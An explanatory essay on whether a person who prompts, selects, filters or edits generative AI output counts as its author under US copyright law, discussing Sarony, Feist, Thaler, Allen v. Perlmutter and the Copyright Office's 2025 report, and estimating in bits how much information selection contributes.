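# Whether AI-generated content counts as a person's work when that person selects, filters or edits the output

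## What copyright asks of an author, and how a generator produces its output

A generator is an AI system that produces text, images, music or video from instructions, called a prompt. An output is what the generator returns, before anyone changes it. Suppose a person who needs a book cover types "a lighthouse in a storm, woodcut style" into an image generator and gets four images. The person keeps the one with the best waves, paints out a stray second lamp, darkens the sky and signs the result. Whether the signed picture counts as that person's work depends on several acts that are easy to mistake for one.

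Typing the instruction is prompting. Keeping one of the four images is selection, and discarding the others is filtering. Here a single decision does both, but a person can also filter without picking a favourite, for example by letting a generator post a poem every hour and deleting only the embarrassing ones. Painting out the lamp is editing, since it changes what the picture contains. Laying out twelve such pictures in a calendar is arrangement.

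The person might want copyright in the picture, credit for it, or both. Copyright is a property right that lets its holder stop others from copying the work. In the United States, it arises as soon as an author fixes an original work in some lasting form. Credit means having one's name on the work, and publishers, prize juries and journals set their own rules for it. People routinely have one without the other. A studio usually owns the copyright in a film that audiences credit to its director, and a painter from 1650 is still credited for a canvas that anyone may now reproduce. So the signature on the lighthouse picture does not affect who owns it, and a refusal from a copyright agency would not make the signature dishonest.

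Copyright has the more exact tests of the two. The American ones rest on a pair of Supreme Court cases that long predate generators.

### Originality, and expression as opposed to ideas

In January 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A lithographic company made 85,000 copies of it, by the trial court's count, and Sarony sued. The company argued that a photograph has no author because a camera only transfers the features of an existing object to a plate. On this view, the chemistry may deserve a patent, but the rest is mechanical and leaves no room for originality.

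In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde. Before the exposure, Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. Justice Samuel Miller defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin; originator; maker", and concluded that Sarony met this definition. Miller allowed that the company might be right that copyright doesn't protect ordinary photographs, but the Court did not decide that question.

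Miller also drew on *Nottage v. Jackson*, an English case of 1883 about a photograph of the Australian cricket team. The owners of a London studio had arranged the sitting and sent an employee to take the picture. The judges held that the employee was the author and that arranging for the picture did not make the owners its authors.

Sarony chose what to put in his picture, such as the draperies, before he took it. The person with the lighthouse chose among images after the generator had already drawn the waves and rocks. Sarony's case does not settle whether choosing in that way makes someone an author, but people still argue from it. Some applicants for copyright compare generators with cameras, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*. The Copyright Office, the US agency that registers copyright claims, instead compares the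 user with a client who hires an artist and gives general directions.

How much creativity copyright requires of an author became clear only in 1991, in a case about a telephone book. Rural Telephone Service, a utility in northwest Kansas, had to publish a directory of its subscribers as a condition of its monopoly. Feist Publications, which was compiling a larger directory covering eleven telephone service areas, offered to pay for Rural's listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 white pages, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious subscribers that Rural had planted to detect copying.

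Rural lost all the same. Justice O'Connor (1991), in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc*, held that originality has two parts: the author must have created the work independently, without copying it, and the work must show at least a minimal degree of creativity. Novelty is unnecessary. If two poets who know nothing of each other happen to write the same poem, both poems are original. The creativity part is so undemanding that the vast majority of works pass, but an alphabetical list of names, towns and telephone numbers does not. Rural had not created those facts, only recorded them. (A compiler's selection and arrangement of facts can be original even when the facts are not, which matters to anyone who assembles many outputs into one work.)

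Some lower courts had protected directories on a "sweat of the brow" theory, under which the labour of gathering facts earned a copyright. O'Connor rejected this theory, writing that copyright "rewards originality, not effort". A person who spends a week generating images of lighthouses before getting a good one therefore does not earn a copyright by that effort alone.

The same opinion restates the distinction between expression and idea. Copyright covers the particular words, shapes or sounds of a work, and anyone may reuse the ideas and facts behind them. Congress wrote the exclusion of ideas into the Copyright Act of 1976. A lighthouse in a storm is an idea, and probably still is if woodcut style is specified, but the exact curve of each wave is expression. A person who supplies the idea and gets the waves from a machine therefore has difficulty claiming authorship of the image, and much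 of what the Copyright Office has since decided about prompts follows from that difficulty.

### The human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, raised the question of whether an author has to be human, which had not come up in Sarony's case or the telephone company's. He applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named as its author the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. He listed himself only as the owner and wrote on the form that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused the application, then refused it twice more on reconsideration. Thaler did not dispute the facts, but argued that the human authorship requirement, the rule that copyright covers only what a human being authored, was unconstitutional and had no support in the statute.

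The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the attack on the statute in March 2025 and left the Constitution out of it. The Copyright Act nowhere defines "author", so Judge Patricia Millett, in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), worked out the meaning from what the Act takes for granted about authors:

- Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property.
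- It generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years.
- Certain rights pass at death to a widow, widower or children.
- A transfer of ownership needs a signature.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions.
- Machines, wherever they come up in the Act, are tools that assist authors.

Millett conceded that no single item on the list is decisive. Some authors have no children, and married women in nineteenth-century America wrote copyrighted books although the law forbade them to own the copyrights. Her argument rests on the items taken together, because replacing "author" with "machine" throughout the Act produces provisions that make no sense, such as one concerning a machine's widow. She also inferred that Congress had adopted the settled meaning of "author", since the Copyright Office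 had formally required a human origin since 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act.

Thaler's best reply was that companies already count as authors. When an employee creates something on the job, the Act makes the employer the owner from the start. Millett answered that the employer is only "considered the author", a phrase that transfers a human's authorship to someone else. This answer relies heavily on the word "considered", though the rest of the list would probably support the conclusion without it.

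The court left undecided the questions that matter most for the lighthouse picture. Thaler argued in court that he was himself the author because he had built and used the machine, but the D.C. Circuit would not consider this because he had not raised it before the agency. Millett wrote that people may hold copyright in works they make with AI assistance, and she called disputes over how much the AI contributed "neither here nor there" in a case where the applicant had disclaimed any human author. Dunning, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection* that the court took no position on whether the Copyright Office demands the right amount of human input.

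Thaler then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Government lawyers opposed him on narrow grounds: Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, told the justices that the case raised no question about how much a person must contribute. On 2 March 2026 the Court turned Thaler down without comment, as Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, reported. A refusal of that kind leaves the lower ruling in place and sets no precedent of its own. Someone who has selected or edited an output is in a different position from Thaler, who told the agency that no person had contributed anything creative. (The pending case of *Allen v. Perlmutter* does put a user's contribution before a court.)

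### Why one prompt gives many outputs

D.C. Circuit judges relied partly on the 1978 report of a commission that Congress had set up to study copyright and new technology. The commission described the computer as an inert instrument that does only what someone directs it to do. This description fits generators poorly, because part of their output comes from a random draw that nobody directs.

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures and teach a neural network to estimate which part of each noisy picture is noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with a grid of random numbers that would look like television static, and it turns the prompt into numbers too. The network estimates what to remove from the static to get closer to a picture that fits the prompt, and the program removes a little of it. These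 two steps repeat, often tens of times, until a clean image remains. The early rounds roughly settle the layout and the later ones the detail. Different static gives the network different faint patterns to build on. The four lighthouse images came from one prompt but four different grids of static, so the tower is on the left in one image and on the right in another.

A number called the seed determines the static. With the same seed, model, prompt and settings, a user will get the same picture, or very nearly. Most users let the program pick a new seed every time. A user can fix the seed instead, but no one can tell in advance what picture a given seed will produce.

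A text generator's output varies because the program usually picks each word at random. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a piece of a word). After "The keeper climbed the", it might give "stairs" 55 per cent, "tower" 25 and "ladder" 10, and divide the rest among thousands of other words. The program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. With these numbers, two runs would agree on the next word about 38 per cent of the time. If five words in a row were each this uncertain, the runs would agree on all five less than 1 per cent of the time. Drawing "ladder" early also changes which words are likely in the rest of the story. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. At zero, the program always takes the most likely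 word and the output hardly varies. Some image generators also work this way, drawing a picture piece by piece.

The prompt still guides the output, since a person who asks for a lighthouse gets a lighthouse. But a short prompt fits an enormous number of lighthouse images, and the model's training and a random draw together determine which one appears, including details such as the curve of the waves. In copyright law, those details are expression.

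### The Copyright Office's framework of January 2025

In August 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office asked for public comments on copyright and AI. It received more than 10,000, about half of them on whether outputs can be copyrighted. The vast majority agreed that material made wholly by AI cannot be, but they disagreed about outputs to which a person had contributed. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the Office says it will decide case by case, based on whether a person had enough control over the expressive elements of the result.

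Prompts alone do not give that control, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025. According to Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), the Office regards prompts as instructions that convey ideas, and holds that even a highly detailed prompt does not control how the system carries it out. Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes Update* (2025) lists the Office's other reasons: models follow instructions inconsistently, fill in the gaps that prompts leave, and return different outputs for identical prompts.

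In the Office's own demonstration, the prompt described a pipe-smoking cat that wore glasses and a robe while it read a Sunday paper, and added instructions on lighting and style. The image contained things requested in the prompt, but nobody had specified the cat's breed, colouring, pose or facial expression, or the incongruous human hand noted in the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

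The variation between outputs is arguably the weakest of these reasons. A photographer who photographs a breaking wave twice gets two different pictures and can be the author of both. And a user who fixes the seed can remove the variation without gaining any more control over the cat's breed. The more damaging reason is that the generator fills in what the prompt leaves out. The Office knew about seeds, and it also considered users who refine a prompt repeatedly. According to Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025), it dismissed the argument from repeated prompting as another version of "sweat of the brow", the theory that had failed to protect Rural's telephone book.

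A person can still get copyright by adding expression of their own. They can give the generator a work they have already made, such as a drawing of the lighthouse, and if it remains perceptible in the output, copyright covers the human work that shows through. They can also modify outputs creatively, or creatively select, coordinate or arrange material from them. These contributions must meet the minimum creativity required in the telephone directory case. Painting out a lamp and darkening a sky might or might not meet it. If they do, the person owns those changes, but anyone can still copy the waves.

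*Copyright Office report on authorship AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) welcomes this opening but doubts that selecting, editing and adapting can be separated from repeated prompting. The objection has some force, since people often do all of these in one sitting, with each choice leading to the next prompt. The Office would presumably reply that an editing tool can let the user decide where a particular element goes, which a prompt alone does not.

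Between March 2023 and January 2025 the Office registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, but each registration covered only the human author's contribution. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts may give the Office's views some weight but need not adopt them. The Office has also promised to revisit its conclusions as the technology changes. Its list of what earns protection includes "creative selection" alongside coordination and arrangement, which suggests a person working with several pieces of material, whereas the person who kept one lighthouse out of four had only one.

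## Choosing one output from many

In 2022, Jason Allen used Midjourney, a commercial image generator that returns four images for each prompt, to make a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing an opera. *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (Allen, 2024) describes his process. He typed a prompt, waited about a minute, studied the four results to see which instructions had worked, then reworded the prompt and tried again. He did this 624 times, generating at least 2,496 images. He estimates that this took about 114 hours, allowing ten minutes to study each set of four.

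The picture Allen settled on, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). He applied to register the copyright in September 2022 without mentioning AI, but the picture had made the national news, and a Copyright Office examiner asked how he had made it. The Office refused to register it that December and twice more in 2023. Allen had also retouched the picture in Photoshop, and the Office was willing to consider registering those changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. He declined, so the dispute is over who, if anyone, authored that image.

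Allen says the Copyright Office's refusals to register his image have cost him money. A man in Australia copied the whole image into his own work and said this was not theft because Allen had never had any rights in it. Registration does not create a copyright, but the man is correct about Allen's rights if the Office is correct that the image has no human author.

### The suit

Allen sued Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, in federal court in Colorado on 26 September 2024 (*Allen v. Perlmutter*). *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) reports that Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen, told the judge that no federal court had yet reviewed the Office's test as applied to a work made by prompting an image generator. Allen asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in August 2025, and the Office did the same in January 2026.

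Judge William J. Martinez had not ruled by 7 July 2026, when the law firm Romano Law wrote that Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal. Another firm, McBrayer, had expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026.

Martinez is reviewing an agency's decision, which limits what he can do. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers argue that he must accept the Office's findings of fact, including those on how Midjourney works, if substantial evidence supports them. Allen points to a 2024 Supreme Court decision that leaves questions of law to the court's own judgment. Each is correct for its own kind of question, so a lot depends on whether Allen's control of the image is a question of fact or of law. If Martinez treats it as a question of fact, a win for the Office might mean only that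 it read Midjourney's manual reasonably. The government says that a win for Allen would require the Office to reconsider his application, not to register it.

### Accidents and adoption

Allen argues that his prompts did not have to specify everything in the image, and he does not claim that they did. The Supreme Court required only slight creativity in the telephone directory case, and Sarony's use of a machine did not stop him from being an author. According to Allen, the Office made up its requirement of control by treating a remark from a 1965 report by the Register of Copyrights as law.

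He also argues that chance has never barred copyright. Photographers keep lucky frames, and he says no court has ever refused one of them a copyright for having too little control over the result. His main authority is *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York about mezzotints, a kind of engraving on metal. The engravers had copied old paintings that were free for anyone to use, but the court held that the prints were distinct versions that originated with the engravers. Judge Jerome Frank added, though the decision didn't require it, that even if a print differed from the painting only because the copyist had bad eyesight or was startled by a clap of thunder, the copyist "may adopt it as his and copyright it".

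Adoption is the idea that a person becomes the author of an unplanned result by accepting it as their own. Frank illustrated it with Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, threw a sponge in a rage, and got the effect he wanted from the splash. Allen's case is similar in one respect, because he accepted an image that he had not fully planned.

The U.S. Copyright Office answers that Frank's remark was dictum (the decision did not depend on it) and that Allen misreads it. In the Office's reading, Frank was discussing accidents in a person's own expression, as when thunder startles an engraver holding the tool, and nothing he wrote lets anyone adopt expression that came from somewhere else. The Office adds that it treats randomness only as evidence of how much of the image came from Midjourney, not as a bar to copyright.

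That reading of *Bell* is the more natural one. The legal scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo accepted adoption in a 2019 article, but only for a person who also performed or directed the execution of the work. Lee, in *Prompting Progress* (2024), replies that prompting is enough direction, and certainly more than throwing a sponge. But the painter who threw the sponge gave no directions because he was making the picture himself, which made the splash his in a way that the folds of an opera singer's dress were not Allen's.

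Lee also argues from patent law, as Frank did. An inventor can patent an accidental discovery without having conceived it in advance, so Lee sees no reason to hold authors to a stricter rule. The parallel is weaker than it looks because a patent covers a useful idea, which the inventor has once they recognise what the accident produced, whereas copyright doesn't protect ideas.

The Office has also overreached by saying that an author must "conceive and execute" the expressive elements of a work, which seems too strict for its own precedents. The startled engraver makes a line without planning it. Sarony may have planned his photograph without making it, because, as Lee notes, an assistant named Benjamin Richardson usually worked his camera. (The Office replies that Richardson played no part in the Supreme Court's reasoning.) So either planning an element or making it may be enough, but Allen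 can show neither for most of the details in his image.

### The collector and the painter

He has made this harder for himself by keeping his prompts secret. He told the Office what kinds of things they covered, such as the scene, tone, colours and era, but not their exact wording, because revealing it would be like explaining a magic trick. The Office therefore could not compare the prompts with the picture. It relied instead on Midjourney's manual, which contains advice to keep prompts short and a warning that whatever users leave out will be random. It also looked at sample outputs. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" had produced twelve green ceramic owls, each with its own shape, shade and eyes.

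The U.S. Copyright Office concludes from this that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney turned them into expression. The Office usually compares an AI user to a client who commissions an artist. Here the client is an art collector who commissions a painting, looks at several attempts and accepts one. The collector is not the painting's author, even if they had the idea for it, sent back a dozen versions and own the canvas.

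Courts have also denied authorship to clients who were more closely involved in the work than that. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what her company's software had to do and how it should sort data, and the court held that she was not an author of the program. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), the court reached the same conclusion about a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), the court sided with a man who assembled a set of maps and had a printer combine them, because he had directed the printer in specific detail and the printer had only to transcribe. These cases suggest that a person can be the author of work someone else carries out if the instructions leave little to decide. Allen's instructions left nearly everything about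 the look of each figure on the stage to Midjourney.

The comparison with a collector is imperfect. A collector's claim to authorship fails against the painter's, but Midjourney cannot be an author, so if Allen is not one, nobody is. The Office also has a precedent for denying copyright when there is no rival author. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court refused copyright in a wildflower garden although no one else claimed authorship of the flowers. It held that a work whose form comes from the forces of nature has no human author, however much care someone took in cultivating it.

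Allen's 114 hours of work do not help his claim, since effort did not give Rural a copyright in its telephone book. The Copyright Office even counts his 624 prompts against him, reasoning that a person who determines what a picture looks like does not have to keep trying until something acceptable turns up. But repeated attempts do not by themselves show a lack of control. People generally gain control of a medium by repetition, and a potter may throw a hundred bad pots before a good one. Allen says that he was learning what each word did and where in the prompt to put it. Still, he learned only how to get closer to a general idea, and nothing in his account suggests that he could have made Midjourney draw a particular sleeve.

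The Office's statements about effort are in some tension. It quotes a 2008 opinion by Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, that courts should look at the final product and not at the process. Yet the Office concedes that Allen's picture would be creative enough, and objects only to the process that produced it. The two positions are compatible if "process" means labour in Gorsuch's opinion and the source of the expression in the Office's objection, which is probably what the Office intends.

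The concession that the Office likes best comes from a footnote in Allen's own motion, where he allowed that picking out one shell on a beach may not make a person the owner of that shell. He presumably meant that it gives the person no copyright in the shell's shape. He could still say that his image, unlike the shell, would not exist without him, because he wrote the prompts. But a commissioned painting would not exist without the collector either, and commissioning it does not by itself make the collector its author.

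### One frame from hundreds

Photographers are the comparison that Allen most needs, because they routinely take hundreds of pictures and keep one.

The scope of a photographer's copyright depends on what the photographer contributed. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co.* (2005), a case about a portrait of a basketball player, Judge Lewis Kaplan distinguished originality in the rendering (angle, light, exposure), in the timing, and in anything the photographer set up in front of the lens. The copyright did not extend to the player's face, torso or hands. *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013) shows that copyright can protect little of a photograph. Donald Harney had photographed a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a Boston church, and Sony restaged the picture for a television film. The appeals court ruled for Sony, holding that Harney's copyright did not cover the pose, the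 clothes, the things the two were carrying, or the church against a blue sky.

Allen cites *Harney* to show that luck does not prevent authorship, but the Office points out that the judges expressly said the case did not involve a moment captured by luck. Neither case depended on picking one frame from many, because the copyright in each photograph arises when it is taken. A photographer who takes 300 frames at a wedding and prints one is also the author of the other 299. Choosing which frame to print does not affect authorship, so an assistant who makes that choice does not become the frame's author.

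The comparison with photography doesn't show that choosing an image made Allen its author. A photographer who gets a lucky frame is already its author before choosing it. If prompting is like taking a photograph, Allen was likewise the author of all 2,496 images before he chose one, including those that left out half of what he asked for. If it isn't, the photographer's lucky frame doesn't support his claim.

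American courts require very little of photographers who claim copyright. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1921 that no photograph, however simple, can be unaffected by the personal influence of its author, and since then nearly every photograph has qualified for protection. Lee imagines Sarony finding Wilde on a park bench and taking a quick snapshot with the camera on automatic. Sarony would get a copyright without posing anyone, arranging any draperies or even focusing. Lee argues that the snapshot would fail if the Copyright Office required as much control of photographers as it does of people who prompt AI.

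According to the congressional report on the Copyright Act of 1976, the producer of a recording of birdcalls can be an author, even though the producer does not decide what the birds sing.

The Office doesn't fully explain why it should demand more of a prompter than courts demand of someone with a phone camera. Part of the explanation may be that a photographer's position and timing determine where everything falls in the frame, and the camera adds nothing to the scene. The photographer can usually see the arrangement before taking the picture, while a prompter sees it only after the generator has produced the image. The other part is that, as *Harney* illustrates, a photographer who merely records something owns little of what the picture shows. Similarly, the producer of the birdcalls gets rights in the recording but none in the birdsong, which anyone else may record. If the same reasoning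 applied to Allen, he would have rights only in whatever he added to the image, which leaves open the original question of what he added.

The photographic case closest to his would be one where someone leaves a camera running unattended and the only creative act is choosing a good still from the footage afterwards. Neither *Mannion* nor *Harney* dealt with such a case.

### Lee's "bare minimum"

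Lee would give Allen a copyright without relying on adoption. His test requires only that a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement of elements in originating the work. He calls this the "bare minimum" and derives it from what the telephone directory case allows compilers of facts. Beyond that, he thinks judges and officials should leave artists alone, and he cites Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who warned in 1903 that people trained only in the law make dangerous judges of pictures. Bishop (2026) urged the Supreme Court to adopt a similar standard in Thaler's case, shortly before the Court declined to hear it.

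To show how the test works, Lee asked Midjourney for a photograph of a tall giraffe behind a red-haired man in a black suit and sunglasses, sitting alone on a bench in Central Park. He picked one of the four results, had Midjourney make four variations of it, and picked the one in which the giraffe loomed over the man's head. In his view, this took at least as much creativity as taking a snapshot of a stranger on a bench, so he should be the author. He accepts that his copyright would be very thin, stopping only identical copies.

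Selection mattered less in this example than it seems to, because Lee thinks the words of his prompt met the bare minimum for authorship before he chose anything. He also typed the single word "love" and got four images. He concludes that he would not be the author of any of them unless he went on to refine one, for instance by moving or changing its elements. So even one of the more generous scholars on this subject does not think that choosing one output from several makes a person its author.

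Lee is even stricter about text. In Lee's view, someone who has a generator write an essay gets no copyright in it, because authorship of prose lies in composing the words. Presumably a person who generates fifty sonnets and keeps the best gets none either. Lee defends treating text differently from images by appealing to convention, since courts have long found authorship of photographs in the selection of elements but have never done so for essays. But the generator composes both the giraffe image and the sonnet, and it is hard to see why that should matter only for the sonnet.

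A more serious problem is that Lee's thin copyright would mostly protect what Midjourney contributed and leave his own contribution free for anyone to use. The elements he selected were a giraffe, a red-haired man, a suit, sunglasses, a bench and a park. A rival can use all of them to generate another image of a giraffe behind a red-haired man on a bench, and will not infringe because the image is not identical. Someone who copies Lee's image exactly does infringe, but that person also takes the giraffe's markings, the creases in the suit and the leaves on the trees, none of which were in the prompt. Copyright in a directory, by contrast, protects the compiler's contribution, because the selection is a pattern across many entries and whoever copies the pattern takes what the compiler added.

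Lee could answer that when he picked the image, he picked its markings and creases too. He could add that he chose at least the giraffe's position when he saw it. This is his best argument, but it works only if choosing a finished thing counts as originating it. The telephone directory case concerned which elements a person puts into a work, and nothing in it suggests that choosing a whole work from several makes the chooser its author. A judge guided by Hand's generosity to photographers could still find for Allen, since the courts have never set a very principled minimum for the creativity a photograph needs. But on the precedents about clients, gardens and engravings, the Office has the better argument about choosing.

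### Rejecting without choosing

Allen spent most of his 114 hours rejecting images. Discarding three images out of four changes the remaining one no more than keeping it does, so filtering and picking a favourite should be treated the same way when deciding who authored a single image.

Choosing a favourite differs from removing bad outputs, as the owner of the hourly poems does by deleting only the embarrassing ones. Allen's image had to please him, but a poem only has to avoid embarrassing its owner, who may never have compared it with another. The difference would matter under adoption, which requires someone to accept a result as their own. Signing one image out of thousands meets that requirement, but failing to delete a poem does not, especially if the owner was asleep when it was posted. A court could therefore accept Allen's reading of *Bell* and still reject a claim by the owner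 of the poems.

The owner would also fail the bare minimum test. Lee requires a creative selection while the work is being made and denies copyright to anything a machine generates autonomously, but the owner's veto comes after the poem is complete.

Filtering, unlike picking a single favourite, can leave a group of works. If the owner deletes poems according to a distinctive taste, the remaining poems may show that taste when read together. Any originality in the selection would belong to the collection, and each poem would be as free to copy as before. When a rejection leads the person to rewrite the prompt, as most of Allen's did, the change in the next image comes from the new prompt rather than from the rejection itself.

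### Models that edit step by step

In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office says that Allen's case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, which offer some ability to edit an image repeatedly with plain-English instructions. Allen says he used version 2 of Midjourney. The Office says that at each stage he could only accept the entire image or reject it and try again, and that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one.

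That description is slightly overstated, because Allen's choice of an image did shape the ones that came next, as it did with Lee's giraffe. The Office itself reports that he used a "variations" feature, which took an image he had chosen and produced four new ones similar to it in style and overall composition. Midjourney still generated a new image each time.

With the newer models, a user who likes the stage but not the green dress can ask for a red one and keep most of the rest. After fifty such requests, the picture combines the user's separate decisions about the dress, the window and the chandelier. The cases about clients would then be less clearly against the user, because the man with the maps won by giving instructions that left little for anyone else to decide.

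The Office does not concede that someone who builds up a picture one instruction at a time counts as its author. By its reasoning, "make the dress red" is still an idea, and the model still determines how the red cloth hangs. But much of its case against Allen is that he could only accept or reject each image as a whole. If the court rules for the Office on that ground, the ruling will do little to settle whether people who work by successive instructions are authors.

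## How much information a choice adds

A person who can only accept or reject images can still have a lot of influence over what a generator produces, if each choice affects the images that come next. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, gives a rough way to calculate how much.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one image from a grid of four takes two such answers (top or bottom row, left or right column), so it supplies 2 bits. Picking one of N outputs supplies at most log₂(N) bits, the number of times N must be halved to reach 1. A choice supplies fewer bits when it is predictable. Someone who always keeps the top-left image supplies none, because the choice could have been predicted with certainty.

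A person who, like Jason Allen, goes through 624 rounds of four images generates 2,496 images. If the rounds are independent and the person keeps one image at the end, that choice supplies log₂(2,496), or about 11.3 bits. If the generator instead starts each round from the image chosen in the round before, every choice affects the final picture, and 624 choices of 2 bits each supply up to 1,248 bits. The person could then have taken any of 4⁶²⁴ routes, a number with 376 digits, although many of them would lead to much the same picture.

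These figures count only choices, not the words of the prompts. That is a big simplification in Allen's case, because his rejections also shaped the prompts that followed. His choices alone probably added close to the lower figure, since the U.S. Copyright Office says each prompt produced a new grid. If he used the "variations" feature only once, that adds 2 bits to the 11.3.

A veto usually adds much less information. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring a choice by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, with a smaller share meaning more information. Suppose the owner of the hourly poems deletes one in a hundred. Each surviving poem then belongs to the 99 per cent of the generator's output that the owner accepts, so the choice adds about 0.015 bits. Over a year that comes to about 126 bits, spread over nearly 8,700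 poems.

### Picking the best of several

The 2 bits in a choice among four only identify a corner of the grid, and the corner makes no difference to the picture. A better measure compares how likely the kept image was, given that the person would pick a favourite, with how likely it was as a single draw. Taking the logarithm of that ratio and averaging it over the images the person might keep gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the best of n draws, it is:

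ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

The result is in nats, which use the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The formula follows from ranking every image the generator could produce on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n draws lands at or below a point u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Images near u are therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as in a single draw. With four draws, the very best images become four times as likely, and one halfway up the scale becomes half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ gives the formula. For n = 4 it gives 0.64 nats, or about 0.92 bits, less than half of the 2 bits in the raw choice. For n = 2,496 it gives about 9.8 bits.

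Machine-learning researchers had commonly treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the draws are independent, the ranking is fixed and has no ties, and the same output is unlikely to come up twice. Their counterexample is a generator with only two equally likely outputs. However many times someone draws from it and keeps the better result, the shift cannot exceed 1 bit, while the formula's value grows without limit. Image generators have far more possible outputs. If no image has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, the error for 2,496 draws is at most about a hundredth of a nat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound in a more general way that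 also covers diffusion models.

The fixed ranking is the least realistic condition, since someone who looks at 2,496 images will probably change their mind about what they want. Allen also kept changing his prompt, so his images did not all come from one distribution. The 9.8-bit figure applies to someone who runs a single prompt 624 times with the same preferences throughout.

### Image files and prompts

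The size of a compressed image file shows roughly how many bits it takes to specify a picture. An ordinary JPEG, 768 pixels on each side, might take 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. Ohayon, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Image Generation with Denoising Diffusion Codebook Models*, made far smaller files by letting a diffusion model fill in whatever the file leaves out. Their program runs the model for 1,000 steps. Where the model would normally add random noise, the program picks the noise pattern from a fixed list that leads closest to the target image. The file is a record of these choices. With 8,192 patterns in the list, each choice adds 13 bits, and the file comes to about 13,000 bits. Doubling the list to 16,384 patterns, as *Turbo-DDCM* (2025) also considers, adds only one bit per choice.

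Selection alone can specify a picture, at least approximately, if there is enough of it. Ohayon and colleagues point out that even with two patterns per step, 1,000 steps could lead to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different outputs, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. But their program has the target image and can calculate which pattern brings the output closer to it, while a person choosing among four finished images can only take what the generator offers. 1,248 bits is about a tenth of the 13,000-bit file, and 11.3 bits is less than a thousandth.

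*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) puts fluent model-written prose at about one nat (1.44 bits) per token. At that rate, a 100-word prompt (about 130 tokens) would carry about 190 bits, and probably more if the person's phrasing is unusual. Picking one image out of 2,496 would then supply about as much information as six words of a prompt, and 1,248 bits of cumulative choices would match more than 600 words.

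### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until around 2016, let people breed pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a small neural network that turns the position of every pixel into a colour. The user picked one or more as parents, and the program randomly altered their networks to produce 15 offspring. Anyone could publish a result, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. A user who picked one picture each round contributed at most 3.9 bits per round, or about 80 bits over an average session of a little over 20 rounds before publishing.

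According to Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, the vast majority of pictures that such networks can draw are meaningless blobs, yet the users found thousands of interesting ones. One line of descent went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. Having a goal from the start might not have helped. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), Woolley and Stanley ran the same breeding algorithm automatically, with the site's skull and butterfly as explicit targets, and it could not find them again.

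The people who bred the car certainly shaped it, but many different users may have contributed its bits. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) reports that long lineages often passed through many users with different strategies and motives. A large total number of bits therefore does not identify an author, and whoever published the car may have contributed only the last 80.

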